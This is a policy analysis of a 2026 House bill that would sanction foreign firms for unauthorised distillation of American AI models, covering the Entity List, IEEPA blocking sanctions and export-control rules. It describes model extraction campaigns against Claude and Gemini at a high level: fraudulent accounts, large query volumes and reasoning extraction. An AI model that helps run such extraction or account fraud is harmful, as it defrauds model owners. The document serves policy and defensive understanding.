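# Sanctions in the 2026 House bill on copying American AI models: the Entity List and emergency economic powers

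## What copying is the bill meant to stop?

American AI companies accuse several Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission. In distillation, a developer asks one AI model questions and trains another on the answers. This is a common and mostly lawful part of building AI, so unauthorized distillation is difficult to define and even harder to detect. In April 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to penalize foreign companies that distill models without authorization.

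### Training one model on another's answers

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training. Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, and software adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Post-training turns that general ability into useful skill. The model first imitates well-made solutions to problems (supervised fine-tuning), then tries hard problems itself and is rewarded when it solves them (reinforcement learning). This outline comes from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

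Post-training requires good examples, which are expensive because someone has to write or check the solutions. In distillation, the developer gets them by sending many questions to a stronger model that already has the skill (the "teacher"), then trains a weaker model (the "student") to produce similar answers. The questions determine which skills the student learns, so training on many thousands of programming answers makes it better at programming in particular.

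A teacher model can also give the student its step-by-step reasoning along with the result. It can remove errors and duplicates from training data, and it can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The teacher's quality matters a lot for grading. CNAS points out that almost any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether every part of a large program still works after it has been converted to another programming language.

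Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and one of its common uses today is to generate training data for language models, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

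Distillation costs less than building the capability independently, partly because the student's developer skips much of the trial and error and paid expert labor that went into the teacher. The developer also pays for access to answers generated on someone else's machines, which leaves its own computing power free for other work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, but it did not specify either fraction.

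Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of making its own model, but it cannot steal a model wholesale, as Toner put it. The teacher's weights, which for a leading model probably fill several terabytes, stay with their owner, and the distiller still needs a base model, engineers and chips. "Theft" and "copying" are therefore loose words for distillation, since the student gains ability at particular tasks and remains a different model. How much distillation has contributed to Chinese models is disputed, and Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep close behind American ones.

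### What permission changes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer closed-source models, whose weights they keep private. Customers send requests and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API, a connection that lets one program query another), on terms the owner sets. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. American firms also use open-weight models. The San Francisco company Anysphere acknowledged in 2026 that the latest version of its coding tool, Cursor, builds on a Moonshot model, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

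Owners of closed models often distill their own models and often let others do so. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. OpenAI gives business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions, and Google's cloud business offers something similar. Academic researchers routinely distill commercial models. Toner said the industry mostly regards this as legitimate, as long as the researchers are not building a commercial rival.

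Unauthorized distillation is technically the same procedure as authorized distillation. The difference is whether the user's agreement with the model's owner allows it. Toner testified that when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic found Chinese firms using their services to train competing models, all three treated it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese laboratory breaks its rules just by having a Claude account.

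It is less settled whether any law beyond contract applies. Toner raised the possibility that recreating a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The House Select Committee on China often uses the word "steal" in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), but it conceded that some of the conduct it describes that way "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly." That uncertainty is presumably one reason to want a new statute.

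Apart from the legal difficulty, unauthorized distillation is hard to detect. A request for a worked programming problem looks the same whether it comes from a student, a software firm or a rival laboratory, and only the pattern across many requests reveals the purpose. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, compared separating unauthorized distillation from legitimate traffic to looking for needles in a very large haystack.

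### Chips, rented computing and three departments

Training the student model requires specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips at once, and serving users then occupies more, because each answer takes computing time. A developer can buy the chips or rent them from a cloud provider and use them over a network (remote access). US export rules bar sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. But as of April 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China, the rules did not stop Chinese firms from remotely using the same chips in data centers in Malaysia or Singapore.

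Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation depends on advanced chips, and that copying therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The claim about chips is plausible, but Anthropic has long favored export controls, which is relevant when weighing its conclusion.

Three departments share the work of restricting foreign companies:

- The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs export controls and keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom suppliers may not send specified goods, software and technology without a license.
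- The Treasury Department, through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), administers most blocking sanctions, which freeze a party's property within US reach and ban Americans from dealing with it.
- The State Department handles the diplomacy, pressing other governments to cooperate and delivering warnings to Beijing.

### The accusations

DeepSeek came under suspicion in early 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivaled American systems at what looked like far lower cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising the matter privately at about the same time. In a report that April, the House Select Committee on China judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had distilled the models, relying in part on what OpenAI had told the committee about R1's phrasing and reasoning patterns.

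The disclosures closest to the bill came in February 2026, all from companies that said they were the victims. On February 12, OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI wrote that most of the unauthorized distillation it had seen on its platform appeared to come from China, with some occasionally coming from Russia.

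Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, reported a rise in extraction attempts against Gemini. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized that campaign in real time and limited the damage. It named no company and attributed the attempts to private firms and researchers around the world. This evidence is good support for the view that the practice is common, but much weaker support for the view that it is chiefly Chinese.

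Anthropic was the most specific. On February 23 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running campaigns that together produced over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange here is a request and its answer. Anthropic broke the total down by company:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replies on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship |
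| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the coordination of software tools |

DeepSeek dominates the political debate but accounts for only about 1 percent of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges may have totaled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process and produce).

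Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It cited network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that had seen the same actors. By its account, Anthropic traced the data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are fairly concrete and would be embarrassing to get wrong. But the public has only Anthropic's description of the evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

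Government bodies made the same accusation in April. The Select Committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published on April 16, accused China of extracting American capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud" and urged BIS to consider all three companies for the Entity List. The committee relied on the February disclosures for its account of who had distilled what. Its own research was mainly on the Chinese market for resold access to American models.

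A week later, on April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4. It said the government had information indicating that foreign entities, "principally based in China," were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill leading American systems. The memorandum commits the administration to sharing information with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, and working with them on defenses. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, without committing to any. Defense One (2026) noted that it names no companies. A State Department cable of April 24, seen by Reuters and reported in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told diplomats to raise the matter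 with foreign governments.

So the names and numbers come from the companies, while the government has added its authority and says it has information of its own. Even *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article written after the memorandum by a supporter of sanctions, described the debate as based so far on disclosures by the targeted laboratories.

China denies all the accusations. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the American claims "utterly groundless" on April 24, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), and the embassy in Washington described them as deliberate attacks on China's progress in AI. After a later accusation against Moonshot over a model it released in July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry again rejected the charge while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation,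 *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

DeepSeek has previously said that it trained its V3 model on data from web crawling and had not intentionally used material that OpenAI's models generated, according to a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News. The statement covers only V3 and OpenAI, and doesn't address Anthropic's accusation. Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about the cable.

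### The bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15. This was after the February disclosures, but a day before the Select Committee's report and eight days before NSTM-4. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, is the original cosponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 22. The bill targets what it calls "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, as well as foreign suppliers of the accounts that make those attacks possible. It does not cover distillation done with the owner's permission.

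The bill's first penalty is placement on the Entity List. BIS and the other agencies on the End-User Review Committee, which decides who goes on the list, would vote on whether to add an offender. As a second penalty, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to block any of an offender's property that comes within US reach, and all transactions in it.

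## How would a company come to be penalized under the bill?

The bill orders an investigation into who has attacked American models and who has sold accounts to barred users. The resulting names go to the officials who control the two penalties; the bill itself does not penalize any company. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in April, section 3 defines the offense and the offenders, section 4 orders the investigation, and section 5 covers the penalties.

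### What counts as an attack

The bill protects closed-source models whose owner is a US person. A model extraction attack is the unauthorized extraction of such a model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also do at least one of these things:

- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
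- violate terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 would meet this definition easily, if Anthropic is right that they relied on fraudulent accounts.

A company can commit a model extraction attack under the bill by breaching the model owner's terms, even if it deceives no one. For example, a Brazilian startup would commit one if it paid for an account in its own name and trained a small model on the answers, in breach of its agreement with the owner. The bill sets no minimum number of queries, and the new model need not compete with the American one.

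In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado supports the bill but objects to this part of the definition because terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and prohibit plenty of conduct that poses little security risk. Maldonado would limit the offense to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The objection is a good one, since the bill as drafted could let an American company widen or narrow the reach of a federal sanctions law by editing its terms of service.

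A single query rarely shows why it was made, so the bill lets investigators infer the purpose from the circumstances. It gives four examples of such circumstances: the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries; their concentration on particular capabilities; the coordinated use of multiple accounts; and a match between the queries and the development timeline of another model.

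Some of this evidence is weak on its own. A firm that sells a coding assistant built on Claude also sends huge numbers of coding requests, and might move its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of release, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. A match with a rival's training schedule is stronger evidence. The bill sets no standard of proof for any of this evidence, which concerns only the purpose of the requests. Investigators would still have to identify who was behind the accounts, which is hard when the accounts are fake.

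Training is not an attack if it complies with the owner's terms, falls within an exception the owner permits, or has the owner's express authorization. This protects a foreign customer who uses OpenAI's own distillation tools, but not a foreign academic whose research the owner merely tolerates. Maldonado asks Congress to add explicit safe harbors for academic research, open-source development and security testing. American researchers have less to fear because both penalties apply to foreign parties, but Maldonado worries that political pressure could later extend the framework beyond its original targets.

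### Who can be an offender

The penalties are mainly for an "entity of concern," meaning a foreign person or company that meets any one of three conditions:

- It is in a country of concern, or its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are there.
- It operates under the direction or control of such a company.
- It "is conducting or attempting to conduct" a model extraction attack on a US-owned closed model.

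China (with Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia are countries of concern from the start. The government could add others from Country Group D:5, the export rules' list of countries under US arms embargoes. To add one, it would have to publish a notice and designate the country through its assessment of attacks.

Attacking a model is enough to make a developer an entity of concern, so the bill also covers developers in countries such as France or the United Arab Emirates, although its stated concern is "foreign adversaries." But this condition is written in the present tense, so a French developer that stopped distilling in 2026 could argue that it was no longer an entity of concern when the investigation began. A Chinese developer that stopped at the same time would still be one because of its address. The drafters probably did not intend this difference.

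The other kind of offender is the fraudulent account network provider, a foreign entity that "knowingly and intentionally" provides accounts that let entities of concern use closed models whose owner bars them because of their location. A provider fits this definition even if its customers don't distill anything. Everyone located in China is an entity of concern, so a reseller who supplies Claude accounts to ordinary chatbot users in Shanghai would qualify.

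The bill makes an exception for tools that serve free expression. Some services make a user appear to be in another country, which lets people in China or Russia reach websites their governments block. A service that creates or transmits location information for that purpose does not count as a fraudulent account network provider "on the basis of this activity alone." It would lose the protection if it also sold accounts to barred users.

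The bill only partly covers resellers outside China and Russia. The first assessment covers only providers that are themselves entities of concern. An independent reseller in Singapore may not be one, because it sells accounts rather than attacking models itself. Later assessments would cover any provider that facilitates attacks, so the reseller could eventually face a vote on adding it to the Entity List. The freeze on property would still not apply, because it is limited to entities of concern. Just Security describes proxy accounts and other access facilitators as "central enablers" of the campaigns, and expects that disrupting those outside China will require help from allied governments.

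The bill also never defines "United States person," though its definitions of "foreign person" and "owner" both depend on that term. It defines "reexport" and "in-country transfer" but never uses either term. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), a nearly identical bill that Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues introduced in August, drops those two terms and defines "United States person." Under the Senate wording, a company organized under US law is a US person even if its parent is Chinese, so it cannot itself be an offender. The House text does not settle whether such a company could be one.

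### Who investigates

Huizenga's original text split the investigation between two departments. The State Department would have decided who the attackers were and published their names. The Commerce Department would have consulted the victims, reported State's findings to Congress and carried out all later assessments.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which Huizenga offered on April 22, gives all of this to Commerce. It replaces State with Commerce in nine places. In the sanctions clause, it strikes the words directing the president to act through the secretary of state and names no other department. That leaves the president free to use OFAC, the usual office for blocking sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that members adopted the amendment by voice vote and then approved the bill 43–0.

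FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement dated June 30, does not reflect the change and still describes the secretary of state as the official who would assess the attacks.

Putting one department in charge is simpler, and BIS is already part of Commerce. It also means the department that identifies a company as an attacker would help decide whether to list it. Other agencies would still have a say, because Commerce must coordinate with the members of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that deals with export licensing. Oddly, Commerce would now have to produce the diplomatic strategy for enlisting allies, which the bill requires as part of the assessment.

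### The assessment and the public list

If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the timetable would run as follows:

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2027 (180 days) | Commerce completes its assessment of attackers and account providers |
| July 30, 2027 (210 days) | Commerce reports to Congress and publishes advice on defenses; the End-User Review Committee votes on Entity List additions |
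| Each year for three years | Commerce sends Congress an updated report with any new names |
| No date set | Commerce carries out "routine" further assessments and publishes the attackers' names; the president decides on blocking sanctions |

The assessment must identify which entities of concern have attacked American models and which are account providers, with no limit on how far back Commerce may look. It must also cover the countries involved, any material help from their governments, the attackers' methods, and the strengths and weaknesses of different detection methods. It must give the number of attempted attacks, and the economic and security damage from successful ones, for the previous two calendar years, which would be 2025 and 2026 if Commerce began work in January 2027. The count would then include the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, but probably little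 of any distillation behind DeepSeek's R1, which came out in early 2025.

Commerce must consult the owners of attacked models, other companies, academic experts and industry groups, though the owners can decline to take part. The bill does not entitle an accused company to notice or a chance to reply.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much the public would learn from the report and the public list. Just Security expects them to improve on current practice, in which Entity List and emergency-powers cases rest on undisclosed evidence. It particularly wants findings on how much each Chinese laboratory relies on distillation, which the public record does not yet establish. Maldonado expects the government to rely on what AI companies tell it without independently verifying it, and would require the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list.

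The bill's wording gives Maldonado good reason to worry. The report must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex, and it goes to two congressional committees with no requirement that anyone publish it. On the public list, Commerce may not disclose an owner's confidential information without permission. Commerce could therefore comply by publishing little more than a name.

The bill calls this public list the "AI Model Extraction Attackers List." Commerce must keep it and post it online "for up to 5 years." It would name companies and individuals that an assessment found had conducted or directed an attack "in the past year." Account providers would not be listed for selling accounts alone. Being listed carries no legal restriction, though a bank or investor might well avoid a listed company. Huizenga described the list as a way to name and shame, according to a local radio report,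 WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*.

Because listing is compulsory and the bill sets no minimum size for an attack, Commerce would in principle have to name the Brazilian startup as well as a laboratory that ran millions of queries. The one-year limit could exclude the best-known suspects. By June 30, 2027, Anthropic's disclosures about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would be 16 months old. Unless Commerce found more recent attacks by those companies, it might have no basis for listing them. The later accusation against Moonshot, over a model it released in July 2026, may or may not fall within the limit, depending on when the querying took place and whether the year is counted back from the assessment or from publication.

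The bill also has no procedure for a company to ask Commerce to remove it from the list, even if the company has stopped distilling or Commerce named it by mistake. The bill does not make clear whether the five years apply to each name or to the list as a whole.

### The vote on the Entity List

By July 30, 2027, the head of BIS would have to have the End-User Review Committee decide by majority vote whether the offenders "should be added" to the Entity List. The committee may vote no, and the bill does not require it to give reasons. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) accurately says that the bill would "prompt consideration" of sanctions.

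The bill is less clear about which offenders the committee must consider. Section 5(a) refers to entities identified as having conducted or facilitated attacks "after the date of the completion of the assessment," and specifies in parentheses that these are the entities identified under section 4(e). Section 4(e) covers routine assessments, which look for attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. Read literally, section 5(a) does not require a vote on anyone for an earlier attack.

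If Commerce finished its assessment on June 30, the vote due by July 30 would cover only attacks that took place in those 30 days and that Commerce had already investigated. The committee might well have nobody to vote on. Section 5(a) sets no further deadlines, so it is unclear when the committee would have to consider an attacker whom Commerce identified in 2028.

Commentators have read the provision more broadly. Just Security describes a vote on entities identified "through the Section 4 process," which would include the first assessment. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise describes a committee vote on "identified entities and their affiliates." Neither discusses the time limit. The memo does object to inconsistent wording in section 5(a), but only because the clause refers to "entities" where the sanctions clause refers to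 "entities of concern."

The literal reading seems stronger, because the sanctions clause refers to both the first assessment and the later ones, while section 5(a) refers only to the later ones. But the broader reading is also reasonable. The vote and the report on the first assessment are due on the same day, which makes most sense if one is meant to follow from the other. Routine assessments also cover "any material changes" to the matters in the first assessment, so Commerce could perhaps use one to include an old attack it discovered late. The Senate bill removes the doubt by referring to both the first and later assessments in each place.

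Huizenga could have fixed the problem in June, when he proposed adding the bill to the annual defense authorization act (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 8800*, 2026). His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) renumbers the sections and incorporates the switch from State to Commerce. Otherwise it repeats the April wording, including the misprint "in a coordinated matter." It also keeps the time limit in section 5(a), either because Huizenga wants it or because nobody had pointed it out to him.

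The practical stakes are modest because the committee can already add companies to the Entity List without a new law. But on the literal reading, the committee would not have to vote on the campaigns that prompted the bill.

The vote also extends to any "affiliate" of an offender, which the bill defines by direct or indirect ownership of 50 percent or more. This is in addition to any subsidiaries covered by the Entity List's own rules. The bill does not specify whether the affiliate must be the owner or the owned company, so a parent that owns half of an offender might count, as well as a company the offender owns. The Senate bill avoids this ambiguity by using the word "subsidiary."

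The bill also does not set a license policy for the companies listed under it. An Entity List entry normally includes such a policy, which states how BIS will treat applications to supply the company and can range from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. Without a set policy, two listed attackers could face quite different restrictions. The bill sets no conditions for removal from the Entity List either. The committee's existing power to vote on removals would presumably apply, but a company that gave up distillation would have no assurance under the bill that this would count in its favor.

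### Blocking sanctions

Under section 5(b), the president "may" impose blocking sanctions on an offender, with no deadline or compulsory vote. IEEPA determines whether the president would first have to declare a national emergency. The power covers entities of concern, including account providers, from the first assessment and later ones. An attack from February 2026 could therefore lead to blocking sanctions even if it did not compel a vote on the milder penalty, the Entity List.

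Just Security supports leaving the decision to the president. It argues that a president can bargain with sanctions by delaying them, making them conditional on a company's conduct or combining them with diplomacy, and that an automatic penalty would rule out these options. Under the Senate bill, by contrast, BIS "shall add" identified offenders to the Entity List and the president "shall" block their property. The president could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest and explaining why.

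The waiver weakens Just Security's objection, because a president could still offer one in return for a change in behavior. The larger difference is that if the president does nothing, the offender keeps its property and its American business under the House bill but loses them under the Senate bill.

How well either penalty worked would depend partly on what information the agencies could share. IAPS notes that the House bill lets AI companies report attacks to Commerce in confidence but does not expressly allow Commerce to share the information with other agencies. Those agencies may need it to decide on sanctions. The memo also recommends treating model extraction attacks as trade secret theft, which would help bring them under a separate 2022 sanctions law. Huizenga's June version does not expressly allow the sharing or treat the attacks as trade secret theft.

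The House bill exempts food, medicine, humanitarian aid and authorized US intelligence, law enforcement and national security activities from the block. It also has an exception for admitting foreigners to the United States when international obligations, such as those to the United Nations in New York, require it. That exception has no effect because the bill contains no visa ban. The drafters probably copied it from another sanctions law that does have a visa ban. The Senate version leaves the exception out.

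Anyone who violates the block, or causes or conspires in a violation, would face IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties. These penalties apply to those who deal with a blocked company, such as an American bank that processes its payments. The bill creates no fine or criminal offense for distillation itself.

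## What does the Entity List forbid?

The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a company. It does not freeze the company's money or forbid Americans to deal with it. The terms of the company's entry determine how much suppliers may still send.

### The ground for a listing

BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. A rule in the Federal Register (2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed companies an explicit right to ask for removal.

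The main test is now in BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a fairly low bar, since the government does not have to show that the company broke any law.

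The regulation gives five examples:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the military of a state that sponsors terrorism;
- certain dealings in conventional weapons;
- obstructing a US check on where exported goods ended up;
- conduct that risks violating the EAR.

Copying an AI model is unlike any of these examples, but they are only illustrative. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) add that the conduct need not involve American exports. The committee could therefore list a company for distillation if it judged the practice a threat to national security. The House bill would make that easier to argue, because its opening section describes model extraction attacks as a threat to "national security and foreign policy interests," nearly the regulation's wording.

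BIS cannot use this section to list a US person. The House bill does not define that term, but under the EAR it includes a company organized under American law, so a Chinese developer's American subsidiary would stay off the list.

### Getting on and getting off

The Commerce Department chairs the End-User Review Committee, which also includes representatives of the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal unless all members agree to wait. Adding a company requires a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote.

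An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. Suppose the State Department opposed listing Moonshot because of trade talks with China, while Commerce, Defense and Energy were in favor. State would lose the vote 3–1 but could appeal. If Moonshot later asked for removal, any one of the four could block it by voting no, and the others would have to appeal to overturn that vote.

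On the day the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill, it also voted 44–0 to approve H.R. 8169, a separate measure to speed up decisions to add, remove or change entries in the list.

The committee's procedure includes no hearing for the company before the vote. Afterward the company can ask to be removed from the list by writing to the chair in English, with its reasons and supporting documents. BIS reviews the request first, with no stated deadline, and the committee then has 30 days to decide. Even if the request succeeds, the restrictions stay in place until BIS publishes the removal in the Federal Register.

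A request for removal from the list is the closest thing a company has to an appeal within the export control system. The committee that listed the company decides the request, and the EAR's ordinary appeals process does not apply to the decision. Only the committee's member agencies can take the decision to a higher body.

Under the regulations, BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, so a developer that gave up distillation could ask to be removed. It would still have to persuade every agency on the committee, and proving that it had stopped would be about as hard as proving that a competitor distills. The committee must also regularly review whether the grounds for each entry still hold.

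Without putting a customer on the public list, BIS can also notify an individual supplier that it needs a license to send specified items to that customer. The national security test is the same as for a listing, but the notice binds only the supplier who receives it. A notice to one chip company could stop that company's unlicensed sales to a suspected distiller while leaving other suppliers free to sell.

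### What suppliers need a license for

A listing covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Whatever the supplier's nationality, the license requirement depends on whether the item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). This broadly means that the item is in the United States, was made there, or falls under one of the rules for foreign-made goods. For example, a Malaysian distributor would need a U.S. license to sell an American-made server to a listed customer in Kuala Lumpur. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user.

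The severity of the restrictions depends on the entry. The widest entries require a license for everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary American goods such as office chairs. Narrower ones cover only some or all of the items on the Commerce Control List, a catalog of products and technologies that BIS considers sensitive, including advanced chips.

The entry also sets the license review policy. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, which BIS describes as the most common policy, it starts from the position that it will refuse. License exceptions let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying for a license, but almost none are available for shipments to a company on the list.

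The rules can also apply inside the United States. An American store may sell a laptop to a visiting employee of a listed developer. But an American engineer who shows the same visitor controlled source code might need a license, because the disclosure can count as an export to the visitor's employer under the EAR.

### Foreign-made chips and the footnotes

Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, so a control that covered only American-made goods would miss most of what an AI developer wants. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* fill part of this gap by making a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions.

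The first condition is about how the item was made. It must be the direct product of specified technology or software that is under US control, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. A chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan can meet this condition if the factory depends on machines developed with American technology. The second condition is about where the item is going, or who will receive or use it.

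For companies on the Entity List, the second condition often depends on a numbered footnote in the company's entry:

| Footnote | Foreign-made items that need a license |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any product of specified American electronics, computing or telecommunications technology; license exceptions remain available |
| 3 | Any product of American software or technology on the Commerce Control List; for Russian and Belarusian military users and their suppliers |
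| 4 | Much the same products as footnote 1, plus those of American information security technology; no license exceptions |
| 5 | Specified chipmaking equipment, depending on who ships it and from where |

Footnotes 1 and 4 apply based on the technology used to make a product, whatever the product is, so even a cheap, ordinary chip can need a license. The footnotes also cover parts for equipment that a listed company has only ordered. For example, a Taiwanese firm could need a license to sell memory chips to a server maker if it knew the chips were going into servers for a developer designated under footnote 4.

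An Entity List entry without a footnote does not extend to foreign-made chips that are otherwise outside the EAR. Suppose a listed Chinese developer orders chips from Taiwan that are too weak to count as advanced. If the developer's entry has no footnote and no other part of the EAR covers the chips, the supplier can ship them without a BIS license. If the entry has footnote 4 and the factory relies on the specified American technology, the supplier needs a license.

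Another foreign direct product rule covers the most advanced chips, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. It applies to chips going to China and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. DeepSeek's suppliers already need a license for those chips, so a footnote on a Chinese developer's listing would matter mainly for less powerful ones. The House bill does not mention footnotes and leaves the committee to decide whether to add one.

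### What a listing leaves alone

The Entity List restricts only exports, reexports and transfers of items. BIS says an American company can still deal with a listed company, but it recommends caution in every transaction.

A listing does not freeze a company's accounts or, by itself, prohibit payments, loans or investments. A bank may send a wire transfer to a listed company, but it would break the law if it financed a sale knowing that the goods were moving in violation of the EAR.

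**Imports.** An American company may buy a listed company's products, because the Entity List restricts exports. But it could need a license to send the listed company American test equipment or unpublished technical drawings.

The EAR control items, so most services fall outside them. A lawyer or accountant may work for a listed developer, but a technician who knowingly repaired illegally exported servers would violate the rules. Rented computing is now a partial exception. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement applies whether or not the customer is on the Entity List.

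Access to a closed AI model is probably a service too, since the user receives answers and not the weights. Listing DeepSeek would therefore probably not be enough to make it illegal for Anthropic to let the company use Claude, unless Claude's answers contained technology that the EAR control. Anthropic's own rules are what bar DeepSeek from using Claude. Just Security nonetheless expects American model platforms with ties to listed laboratories to face a considerable burden in screening their customers.

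The EAR do not apply to most software and technology that is already public. Under section 734.7, material counts as published once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on a public website is one way to publish it. A listed developer can therefore download American open-source programming tools and open-weight models, and the companies that posted them need no license. The exclusion applies whether a model's weights are software or technology.

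Some published encryption software, however, remains subject to the EAR unless it meets further conditions, and a model whose license restricts who may pass it on might not count as published. The exclusion also doesn't cover unpublished code, so an American company that sent a listed developer such code for adapting an open-weight model would be exporting software.

### Penalties for suppliers

The penalties for breaking these rules fall mainly on suppliers and those who help them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away a violator's right to export.

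BIS can impose civil penalties on a supplier that did not know it was breaking the rules. Large companies have been penalized, including Bosch, the German engineering group. Bosch shipped sensors to affiliates of the Chinese company Huawei without a license and received a $36 million civil penalty, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. The sensors were a type common in phones and cars. Bosch also agreed with the Justice Department to give up its profits from the sales.

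In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved two bills. H.R. 5853 would raise the maximum civil penalty, and H.R. 8202 would give the government ten years to bring a case.

### Subsidiaries and part-owned companies

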